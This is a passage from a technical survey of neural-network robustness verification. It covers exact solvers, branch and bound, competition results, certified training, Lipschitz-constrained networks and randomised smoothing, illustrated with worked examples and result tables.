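These are worst-case results. Marro and Lombardi chose networks to suit their proof and did not consider whether training would produce them. A result about typical networks would need assumptions about the data, and such proofs are rare. For some restricted classifiers, such as those that compare a quadratic polynomial with a threshold, a fast algorithm either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

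NP-completeness also does not determine the size at which a problem becomes impractical. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, each with up to 100 variables, encoded as ReLU networks. Three of the seven verifiers solved all 100 formulas.

### One whole number for each undecided ReLU

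A mixed-integer programme is a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues use one to describe a ReLU network exactly. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output a, they add a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

The third inequality forces a to be 0 when δ is 0, and the fourth forces a to equal z when δ is 1. A stable ReLU doesn't need δ. If δ could take fractional values, the four inequalities would describe the triangle relaxation, so the method gets past the convex relaxation barrier by requiring δ to be a whole number.

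The solver can then minimise the distance from x directly, without a binary search, while requiring that another class score at least as high as the predicted one. In the example network, this requirement is a1 + a2 ≥ 1. The two whole-number variables have four possible settings, which are the same four cases that gave the ℓ∞ radius by hand. The smallest distance among them is again 1/2.

On a real network, the running time depends heavily on the limits l and u. Tjeng and colleagues' program, MIPVerify, starts with interval limits, which are quick to compute. It solves linear programmes for tighter limits only where the intervals don't show whether a ReLU is active or inactive. Tjeng and colleagues checked which parts of the design mattered by removing one at a time and testing a small convolutional MNIST network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

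| Version of MIPVerify | Mean time per image |
|---|---|
| Complete | 3.5 s |
| Linear programmes for every limit, without trying intervals first | 7.8 s |
| Limits valid for all possible images, not just those within the radius | 58 s |
| The larger of −l and u in place of both limits | 4,598 s |

The complete version usually finished before it had to try either value of any δ. The limits alone had settled the question.

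This explains why the total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to running time. The number of unstable ones predicts it much better, as these MNIST results at the same radius show:

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained to make proofs easier | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
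| Large convolutional, trained to make proofs easier | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, trained with a semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The smallest network took longest because it had many unstable ReLUs and the solver could not rule out any of the wrong classes in advance. For the two networks trained to make proofs easier, the solver ruled out between six and seven on average.

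Such figures depend heavily on how the network was trained. On the largest network in the study, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 units, the solver reached its 20-minute limit on 0.31 per cent of the images, but the network classified only 27 per cent of the test images correctly.

Researchers can also use exact solutions to measure how loose the fast bounds are without relying on an attack. On small fully connected MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best ℓ∞ lower bound from the fast verifiers of the time was less than half the exact distance.

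Finding exact distances for many inputs still takes a lot of computation. Marro and Lombardi ran MIPVerify on about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with nine networks per dataset. The networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and the best CIFAR-10 network was only 56 per cent accurate. The experiment, including the attacks run alongside the solver, took about 45,000 core-hours, or slightly more than one core-hour per image-network pair. Even so, the solver failed to establish the optimum in 12 per cent of MNIST cases and 16 per cent of CIFAR-10 cases.

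### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers use branch and bound, which verifiers can also run with faster bounds of their own. If the lower bound on the margin over the whole region is not positive, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. That ReLU is linear in each case, so its relaxation error disappears. The verifier bounds each case again, drops those with a positive bound, and splits the rest. It stops early if it finds an actual adversarial example.

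Consider the example network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, where the true smallest margin is 0.2.

1. With both ReLUs relaxed, the lower bound is 1 − 3r = −0.2, so the verifier has to split.
2. With the first ReLU off, only the second contributes, and the bound becomes 1 − 2r = 0.2. This case is safe.
3. With the first ReLU on, the bound is 1 − (3/2)·x1 − (1/2)·x2 − r. Its lowest value is at the corner (r, r), where it is again 1 − 3r = −0.2.
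4. The verifier splits this second case on the other ReLU. With both on, the margin is 1 − 2·x1. With only the first on, it is 1 − x1 − x2. Neither falls below 1 − 2r = 0.2, so the whole region is safe.

The first split leaves the certified radius at 1/3, because one of its two cases gives no better bound than the original problem. The second split raises it to 1/2, the exact radius. The verifier ends with three cases instead of four, because the case with the first ReLU off needs no further split.

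Splitting k unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2^k cases. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is linear and a linear programme gives the exact answer, so the procedure always finishes in principle. In practice, its speed depends on how soon the bounds become positive, and therefore on which ReLU the verifier splits first.

A verifier can also split the input region. Cutting the example network's input box in half at x2 = 0 narrows the bounds on both ReLUs and raises the certified radius from 0.333 to 0.375. Further cuts bring it closer to 1/2. Splitting inputs works well when there are only a handful of input values, but a photograph has thousands, and halving the range of one pixel barely changes the bounds. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

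The verifier α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with CROWN's linear bounds and runs them on a GPU. When a split fixes a ReLU as on, only inputs with z ≥ 0 count, but CROWN takes the minimum over the whole box. The verifier therefore subtracts β·z, with β ≥ 0, from the linear lower bound. This lowers the function where z is positive, so the bound remains valid, and raises it where z is negative, so points outside the case are less likely to determine the minimum. The verifier tunes both β and the slopes α by gradient ascent. It also adds cutting planes and, for smaller networks, can hand the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

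NeuralSAT, another leading verifier, uses a technique from programs that solve logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of ReLU states cannot produce a counterexample, it records that combination and skips other cases that contain it.

### Searching outwards from the input

GeoCert, which Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis published in 2019, finds the radius by searching outward from the input x, region by region. A ReLU network divides the input space into flat-sided regions, one for each combination of ReLU states, and is linear within each region. GeoCert starts in the region that contains x and lists the distances from x to the region's sides and to any piece of the decision boundary inside it. It then repeatedly crosses the nearest side on the list and adds the sides and boundary pieces of the region beyond. When the nearest item on the list is a piece of the boundary, its distance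 is the exact radius. The distance to the nearest item never decreases during the search, so it gives a certified radius if the search has to stop early.

The example network has four wedge-shaped regions that meet at (0, 0), so the search enters all of them at once. In the right-hand wedge both ReLUs are on, and the margin 1 − 2·x1 reaches zero at a distance of 1/2. In the upper and lower wedges the boundary is at an ℓ∞ distance of 1/2 and an ℓ2 distance of 0.707. In the left-hand wedge both ReLUs are off and the margin is always 1, so there is no boundary. The nearest piece of the boundary is therefore at a distance of 1/2 in both norms.

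However, GeoCert must enter every region closer to x than the boundary, and the number of such regions can grow very quickly with the number of neurons. Branch and bound can rule out a large group of regions with a single positive bound.

### A game on a grid

Wu and colleagues search through changes to the input rather than analysing the hidden neurons. Their method needs only the network's outputs and a Lipschitz constant, so it also applies to networks without ReLUs.

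They first replace the continuous input space with a grid. Starting from x, the grid contains every input that can be reached by changing input values in steps of size τ. Let D be the distance from x to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. The maximum safe radius cannot be larger than D, but it may be smaller, because a closer adversarial example may lie between grid points. Every input lies within a distance h of some grid point, where h is τ/2 for ℓ∞ distance and √n·τ/2 for ℓ2 distance with n input values. If the margin at every safe grid point is at least h times the Lipschitz constant, no input within h of a safe grid point can change class. It follows that

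D − h ≤ R(x) ≤ D.

In the example network, a step of 0.3 puts the nearest adversarial grid point at (0.6, 0), an ℓ∞ distance of 0.6. The Lipschitz constant is 2 and h is 0.15, so the required margin is 0.3. All closer grid points have a margin of at least 0.4, so they meet the condition, and the maximum safe radius lies between 0.45 and 0.6. With a step of 0.24, the nearest adversarial grid point is at 0.72, and subtracting 0.12 would give an incorrect lower bound of 0.60. Checking the condition reveals the error, because the margin at the grid point (0.48, 0) is only 0.04, below the required 0.24.

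For ℓ2 distance, the condition fails on any input with more than four values once the region reaches an adversarial grid point. Undoing one step of the nearest such point gives a grid point closer to x, so it must be safe, but it is only τ away from an adversarial example. The condition requires a distance of at least √n·τ/2, which is 14τ for the 784 values of an MNIST image. In ℓ2 distance, the grid can therefore prove a smaller region safe, where all margins are large, but it cannot determine an image's radius to within h.

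Wu and colleagues describe the search for D as a game in which two players take turns. The first chooses a feature, which is a group of pixels, and the second changes one value in that group by τ. The game ends when the class changes or the distance from x exceeds a preset limit. To find the maximum safe radius, the players cooperate to minimise the final distance, so their best joint play leads to the nearest adversarial grid point.

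The upper bound comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play board games. Each round follows a promising line of moves to the edge of the tree explored so far, adds the possible next moves, and plays randomly from each of them until the game ends. Later rounds favour moves that have led to short distances but still try neglected ones. The distance to the closest adversarial example found so far is always a valid upper bound, so the bound never gets worse as the search continues.

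The lower bound comes from A*, a method for finding shortest paths. It always extends the grid point with the smallest sum of the distance already travelled and an estimate of the distance remaining. The estimate is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, which never exceeds the true remaining distance. Once the search has examined all sequences of moves up to a given length without finding an adversarial example, the lower bound rises to the distance that corresponds to that length. This lower bound applies to D and extends to the inputs between grid points only where the margin condition holds.

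Both bounds converge on D if the searches run long enough, but the time required grows exponentially with the number of input values. An MNIST image allows up to 1,568 moves at each turn, since any of its 784 values can go up or down. Wu and colleagues estimate the size of the full game tree at roughly 1,000²⁰ for small images and 50,000¹⁰⁰ for larger ImageNet photographs.

The wide bounds on one MNIST image mentioned earlier, 0.012 and 2.84, came from a few rounds of these searches. Each round of the tree search took minutes. Rounds of A* also took minutes at first, but this grew to hours as the tree expanded.

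In a further test on the same image, Wu and colleagues divided the pixels into ten features and allowed changes to two of them, then three, and so on up to all ten. They kept the effort constant at ten rounds of tree search and 1,000 of A*. The gap between the bounds widened as they allowed more pixels to change.

In a competitive version of the game, the first player tries to make the distance as large as possible, which reveals the feature that is hardest to exploit. For a CIFAR-10 image of a ship with ten features, three rounds of search showed that an ℓ2 change of 1.75 was enough to fool the network by changing any one feature, while at 0.48 at least one feature was still safe.

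### What exact verifiers can handle

Progress has been tracked longest on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The standard benchmark has 186 questions about them, such as whether a network always gives a suitable advisory within some range of aircraft positions and speeds. Early verification took between seconds and days per question, and some runs never finished. At the 2025 VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verifiers, Kaulen and colleagues set a limit of 116 seconds per question, and three verifiers answered all 186. One of them, nnenum, ran on 64 processor cores without a graphics processor.

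Teams in the contest run their verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. Each question has a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits within one benchmark may total at most six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Seven verifiers completed the 2025 contest, which had 16 regular benchmarks and nine additional ones. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the regular benchmarks, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437.

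All 124 questions that α,β-CROWN left open concerned image classifiers. Its results on some of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Input values | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 175 of 200 |
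| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 of 200 |

These shares are not certified accuracies, because the organisers of the three image benchmarks removed images that plain CROWN could already prove safe, to keep the benchmarks difficult. The verifier would settle a larger share of an ordinary sample of images.

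The number of parameters is only part of what makes a network hard to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU. The two transformers in the contest had only two or three layers and classified about 60 per cent of images correctly. The verifier still left unanswered more than a third of the questions about them, even at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255.

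α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. But the questions ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. When only one pixel can change, few ReLUs are left undecided, even in a huge network.

Each contest question also covers only one region. Finding a radius by binary search takes about ten such questions, and those for radii just above and just below the true one tend to be the hardest. VNN-COMP scheduled its next contest for July 2026, so the 2025 figures may no longer reflect the limit of what verifiers can do.

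### How the radius varies between inputs

A fast enough verifier makes it practical to find the radius of many inputs and study how the values are distributed. Bosman, Berger and colleagues did this in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* for 12 MNIST networks that other verification studies often use. For each correctly classified image, they looked for the "critical ε", the largest ℓ∞ radius at which a complete verifier can still prove the image safe. They tested only a fixed set of radii, so the result can be slightly below the maximum safe radius, and further below it when some queries run out of time or memory.

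One search method runs several queries at different radii in parallel and uses whichever finishes first. For example, if one query proves that a radius of 0.02 is safe, the verifier can cancel the query at 0.01. This helps because running times are unpredictable, and an ordinary binary search can get stuck on one difficult radius.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test supported a log-normal distribution of radii, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. Most images have fairly small radii and a few have very large ones. Suppose the median radius is 0.02 and one standard deviation is a factor of 2. About 16 per cent of images would have a radius below 0.01, and another 16 per cent would have one above 0.04. The mean would be about 0.025, a quarter higher than the median.

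If the log-normal pattern holds for a network, two numbers describe its robust accuracy at every radius, and a sample of images is enough to estimate them. But Bosman and colleagues found that most of the networks they trained on adversarial examples did not follow the pattern, and that their convolutional networks generally did not either, regardless of how they were trained.

The distributions of radii for training and test images did not differ significantly, so radii measured on one set of images were a fair guide to new images of the same kind. Predicting the radius of an individual image was harder. An image with a large radius on one network usually had a large radius on the others too, but the correlation was weaker for test images than for training images. Some images that were misclassified after a small change on one network needed a much larger change on another.

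Complete verification of the convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, took too much computation to give reliable distributions. Images whose regions contain many unstable ReLUs take longest to verify, so the queries that time out are unlikely to be a random sample, and a distribution based only on the finished queries may be biased.

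## Can a network be trained so that its radius is easier to prove?

A better verifier can raise a certified radius, and so can changing the network, because two networks with the same maximum safe radius can differ greatly in how much of it a fast method can prove.

Suppose the example network's first layer gives x2 less weight, so that the two hidden neurons receive x1 + a·x2 and x1 − a·x2, with a between 0 and 1. The two ReLU outputs still sum to at most 2r in the box of half-width r, so the ℓ∞ radius at (0, 0) is 1/2 for every a. But the interval bound on the margin is 1 − 2(1 + a)r, which certifies a radius of 1/(2 + 2a). The certified radius rises from 1/4 at a = 1 to the exact value of 1/2 at a = 0.

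The change that makes the network easier to certify can also make it less accurate. The original network puts the point (0, 2) in class B, with a margin of −1. Once a falls below 1/2, the network puts that point in class A, which is wrong if B is the correct class.

### Training against the worst case

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which is a number that is large when the correct class scores poorly against the others. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, ln(1 + Σ e^(−m_i)), where m_i is the score of the correct class minus that of another class i. Robust training tries to reduce the largest loss anywhere within a radius ε of each training input:

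minimise over θ the average of max { loss(θ; x′, y) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε },

where θ stands for the weights and y for the correct class. Finding the inner maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, so training has to use an approximation.

Adversarial training runs an attack and uses the loss at the input it finds, which is at most the true maximum. Certified training replaces each m_i with a proved lower bound, which makes the loss an upper bound on the true maximum. When the bounds come from interval bound propagation, the method is called IBP training.

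For the example network at ε = 0.4, an attack can find the point (0.4, 0), where the margin is 0.2 and the loss is 0.60. The interval bound on the margin is −0.6, which gives a loss of 1.04. The margin at (0.4, 0) doesn't depend on a, so adversarial training doesn't change a. Certified training reduces a because the interval loss falls as a falls.

Large networks show the same difference. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 73 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images under attacks at 2/255. A branch-and-bound verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, was run on 500 images and certified only 1.2 per cent of them at 2/255 and none at 8/255.

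### Why a looser bound can train better

Training with interval bounds has given higher certified accuracy than training with CROWN's bounds, even though CROWN's are tighter. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that traced this to the difficulty of the optimisation. Training adjusts the weights by following the slope of the loss, which works best when the loss changes smoothly. Interval bounds vary continuously with the weights, but CROWN's lower line for a ReLU switches from slope 0 to slope 1 when u exceeds −l, so a tiny change in a weight can make the bound jump.

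Interval training also produces networks for which intervals are fairly accurate. In the example network, reducing a by 0.1 raises CROWN's bound, 1 − (2 + a)r, by 0.1r and the interval bound by 0.2r. Training on the looser interval bound therefore gives a gradient twice as large towards the network that is easy to certify. The final certificate need not be as loose, because a tighter verifier can measure the radius after training.

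Too much of this pressure harms accuracy. Müller and colleagues found that most linear and convolutional layers widen the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. To keep the final bounds narrow, training has to keep the weights small and many ReLUs inactive, which limits what the network can learn. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, pure IBP training typically gives a clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images classified correctly) of only about 67 per cent.

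### Mixing bounds with attacks

Newer methods combine the two kinds of training. SABR, the method that Müller and colleagues introduced, computes interval bounds over a small part of the region:

1. Run an attack to find a point with a high loss within ε of the input.
2. Choose a smaller half-width τ = λε, with λ between 0 and 1.
3. Move the point inwards if necessary, so that the box of half-width τ around it stays inside the original region.
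4. Compute interval bounds over this small box and use them in the loss.

For the example network at ε = 0.4 and λ = 1/4, the attack point (0.4, 0) moves to (0.3, 0). In the small box, neither ReLU exceeds 0.5, so the bound on the margin is 0. This lies between the full box's bound of −0.6 and the true minimum of 0.2.

Shrinking the box reduces the error more than proportionally. In trained networks, most ReLUs have negative inputs. Müller and colleagues proved that under this kind of imbalance, halving the width of a ReLU's input range more than halves the average width of its output range.

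MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses instead:

(1 − α)·(loss at the attack point) + α·(loss from the interval bounds).

At α = 0 this is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is IBP training. The best values of α can be very small. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 in a closely related loss on TinyImageNet. Lowering α raised clean accuracy and empirical robust accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell sharply.

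Neither mixed loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. The certificate comes from running a sound verifier on the trained network, often with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the new network to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original image, and adds an interval loss. CC-Dist, introduced in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains the new network to match the teacher's last hidden layer instead of its output.

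### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant is the cheapest certificate, but in an ordinary network the product of layer norms usually makes it far too small. A 1-Lipschitz network contains only layers that never enlarge a change, so the whole network cannot enlarge one either. For ℓ2 distance, Brau and colleagues give the certificate as

R(x) ≥ m(x)/√2.

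Here the constant of 1 applies to the full list of scores. If that list moves by a distance d, one score can fall by d/√2 while another rises by d/√2, so the margin can shrink by at most √2·d. A margin of 1 therefore certifies a radius of 0.71 after a single evaluation of the network.

This bound can be loose even when every layer's norm is limited to 1. A layer may preserve changes in one direction and shrink them in all others. If the preserved directions don't line up from layer to layer, the network's true Lipschitz constant is far below 1 and the certificate understates the safe radius. Designers therefore use orthogonal weight matrices, which only rotate or reflect their input and so preserve the size of changes in every direction.

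Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep a weight matrix W orthogonal:

- A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix pushes W towards orthogonality, but usually leaves it slightly off, so the constant is no longer strictly 1.
- A formula such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ) turns any square matrix θ into an orthogonal one, and training adjusts θ.
- The training algorithm can start from an orthogonal matrix and move only along the set of such matrices.

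Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the last approach in *LipNeXt* to train networks with one to two billion parameters. Each training step is small, so a few terms of a series approximate the matrix exponential well. Once per pass through the data, the program resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one. They also replaced convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts by one pixel. They had proved that a convolution on a single channel, with pixels wrapping around at the edges, preserves all lengths only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign.

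A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 still has only a small certified radius if its margins are tiny, so the training loss has to enlarge them. One option is to penalise every training input whose margin is below √2·ε, the smallest margin that certifies a radius of ε.

Orthogonal matrices suit ℓ2 distance, but ℓ∞ distance needs different building blocks, such as those in SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022). Each of SortNet's scores can change by as much as the ℓ∞ distance the input moves, so the certified radius is half the margin between the top two scores. Transformers are harder to adapt because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

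### What the guarantee costs

The table compares certified networks with adversarially trained ones of the same seven-layer convolutional design. The last column gives empirical robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The ImageNet figures are from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, and the others are from Melis and colleagues.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Certified network: clean | Certified network: certified | Adversarially trained: clean | Adversarially trained: survived attack |
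|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% | 88.7% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% | 73.6% | 42.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.1% | 28.2% | 46.8% | 33.2% |
| ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% | 40.3% | 25.3% |

SortNet does better on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 54.8 per cent and a certified accuracy of 40.4 per cent. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) raised certified accuracy to 41.8 per cent by adding generated images to the training set. At 2/255, however, SortNet's certified accuracy was only 56.9 per cent.

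The gap between the certified share and the share that survived attacks has two causes. The certified network may be less robust, and the verifier may fail to prove some of the robustness it has. Attacking the certified network as well helps to separate them. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 36.7 per cent of images survived this attack, so 5.3 of the 6.2 percentage points in the gap come from the network being less robust and at most 0.9 from the verifier failing to prove robustness. At 2/255 the two parts are 4.0 and 3.3 points, and on TinyImageNet they are 2.0 and 3.0. The split is approximate because a stronger attack could lower the surviving share on either network.

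Certified training doesn't always make a network more fragile. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, Melis and colleagues certified 94.0 per cent of images, while 93.8 per cent survived attacks on the adversarially trained teacher.

The gap is much wider when the adversarially trained network can be of any size. Brau and colleagues put the best empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74 per cent, against SortNet's certified 41.8 per cent at 8/255. It is hard to tell how much of this 32-point difference is due to each of the two causes, because verifiers can prove almost nothing at that radius, even about small adversarially trained networks.

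For ℓ2 distance, the largest 1-Lipschitz networks have much higher certified accuracies. These are the best results that Hu and colleagues report for their own networks:

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network had 512 million parameters and was trained partly on generated images. Each ImageNet network had two billion parameters and used no extra images. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, the best earlier 1-Lipschitz network that Hu and colleagues list certified 14.2 per cent. At a radius of 36/255 the lead was small, since an earlier network with 86 million parameters had certified 40.7 per cent using generated images.

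The 81.7 per cent in this table and the 35.8 per cent in the previous one come from very different tasks. An ℓ2 distance of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, allows each value to change by only 0.65/255.

Ordinary accuracy also falls sharply on ImageNet. The network certified at a radius of 1 classifies only 41 per cent of unaltered images correctly, while conventional classifiers exceed 80 per cent.

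### How much of the progress is tuning?

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) argues that comparisons of certified training methods have been unreliable. Most papers report a single network per method, although each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. A method that looks better may only have been tuned more carefully, or tuned for a different balance between clean and certified accuracy.

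They gave four methods the same budget, 300 training runs per benchmark, and used an optimisation program to choose settings such as the learning rate, the training radius and the weight of the interval loss. For each method, they kept every network that no other network from that method beat on both clean and certified accuracy. Older methods improved considerably. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP, from 2020, rose from 67.6 per cent clean and 57.1 per cent certified accuracy in an earlier benchmark to 76.3 and 60.9 per cent. SABR reached 82.0 and 64.1 per cent, close to the best results from methods with teachers. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP reached 30.7 per cent certified accuracy, above the 28.2 per cent of AD-CERT.

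At 8/255, years of work on these methods had added about three points of clean accuracy and left certified accuracy almost unchanged. Well-tuned IBP training, a method from 2018, certified 35.4 per cent of images with a clean accuracy of 51.0 per cent, while MTL-IBP certified 35.3 per cent with a clean accuracy of 54.2 per cent.

A more basic problem is that researchers commonly choose their settings using the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison to make their results comparable with earlier ones. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with settings chosen on a separate part of the training data. At 2/255, every network tuned this way did worse than at least one network tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 almost every one did. They conclude that published figures substantially overstate how well these methods work on new images. This caveat also applies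 to the figures given here for IBP-based methods.

The choice of teacher can matter too. Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist at 2/255 with their own teacher and most of the original settings, and certified 59.8 per cent of images instead of the published 64.6 per cent. They say the teacher is the main remaining difference, but that more tuning might close part of the gap.

### Robust training is hard in the worst case

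Certified training may stop at a poor network even when a better one exists. Marro and Lombardi proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient method can avoid this in every case. They studied the problem of deciding whether some permitted choice of weights makes a ReLU network robust at a given input. The problem would be trivial without a restriction on the weights, since a network whose weights are all zero gives every input the same class.

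An attack has to find one input that changes the class, while robust training has to find weights for which no input in the region changes it, so even checking proposed weights is coNP-complete. Marro and Lombardi showed that the training problem is Σ2P-complete. Σ2P contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could answer any NP question instantly, and most complexity theorists believe it is strictly larger than NP. If so, robust training would remain hard in the worst case even with a perfect, instant verifier.

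The proof again turns a logical formula into a network, but this time some of the formula's variables become weights and the others become inputs. The network is robust exactly when the weights make the formula false for every choice of inputs.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that this difference in difficulty helps explain why new attacks so often break defences. They note that logical problems with the same "there exists, for all" structure are also much harder in practice than ordinary satisfiability problems. But this too is a worst-case result, and certified training does find weights that make the network provably robust on many real inputs. The result doesn't show how much accuracy or robustness a better training method could still gain.

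### Must accuracy be lost?

Some researchers argue that robustness and accuracy conflict for some tasks, however good the training. Tsipras and colleagues argued for this view in 2019 using a simple statistical model.

Suppose one input value is either 1 or −1 and indicates the correct class 95 per cent of the time. Another 10,000 values are noisy, with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. The mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct class 99.9 per cent of the time. But an ℓ∞ change of 0.06 can shift every noisy value enough to make them look exactly like those of the other class. A classifier that is robust to this change has to ignore the noisy values and rely on the first one, so its accuracy is at most 95 per cent.

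Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, reply that such a model is a poor guide to tasks where people want robustness, because its two classes overlap and the same input can belong to either. If inputs from different classes are always at least 2ε apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust within ε at each of them. They cite Yang and colleagues (2020), who found such separation in standard image datasets.

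However, separation in a dataset is only weak evidence against the conflict. In the numerical example, two random inputs from different classes almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one value, and separation requires only 0.12. A sample from that model would therefore pass the test even though the conflict exists. We can't tell from a finite sample whether all possible images from two classes are separated.

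Mangal and colleagues also argue that a network can be easy to certify without giving up accuracy. They cite Leino's (2023) proof that every separated task has an accurate, robust function whose margin, divided by its Lipschitz constant, equals the distance to the decision boundary at every input. The proof shows only that such a function exists. A ReLU network needs more capacity to approximate it than to be merely robust, and training might not find it.

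Results for larger 1-Lipschitz networks partly support this view. Hu and colleagues added capacity to a 32-layer network by widening its layers from 1,024 to 4,096. On 400 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy rose from 40.5 to 51.7 per cent, and certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 rose from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. However, the gap between the two grew from 17.6 to 21.7 points.

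## What does randomised smoothing certify?

Unlike certified training, which changes a network's weights so that a verifier can prove more about it, randomised smoothing changes only how the network is used. It classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. The certificate depends only on how many copies receive each answer, so the method works with a network of any size or design. However, the certificate holds at a stated confidence and applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

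### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. The method adds independent normally distributed noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to every input value. Let p be the probability of the original network's most likely class under this noise at an input x. If p is above 1/2, no change with an ℓ2 length below

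R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A class that wins 84 per cent of the votes has a radius of about σ, and one that wins 97.7 per cent has a radius of about 2σ.

This formula treats all the other votes as if they went to a single rival class. If the runner-up class has a probability of at most q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, that is 0.77σ, about three times the 0.25σ from the simpler formula. Most programs still use the simpler formula because it requires a bound on only one probability.

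### Why the worst case is a half-space

A high p shows only that random noise rarely changes the class. The proof turns this into a claim about every input within R. It uses nothing about the network except p, so it must hold for every classifier with the same p.

1. Move the input from x to x + δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, so points ahead in the direction of δ become more likely and points behind become less likely. For normal noise, the ratio of new to old likelihood depends only on a point's position along δ.
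2. Find the classifier that loses the most votes for class A in this move. It gives class A to the points whose likelihood falls by the largest factor, until those points have a total probability of p at x. They fill a half-space, the region behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. This step is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.
3. The boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, because a normal distribution has probability p behind a boundary at that distance.
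4. After a move of length d, this classifier still gives class A a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). That is above 1/2 as long as d is below σΦ⁻¹(p), and every other classifier with the same p keeps at least as many votes.

No method can certify a larger radius from p alone, because the half-space classifier changes its answer just beyond R. If the original classifier is a half-space, smoothing doesn't change it, and the certified radius equals the maximum safe radius.

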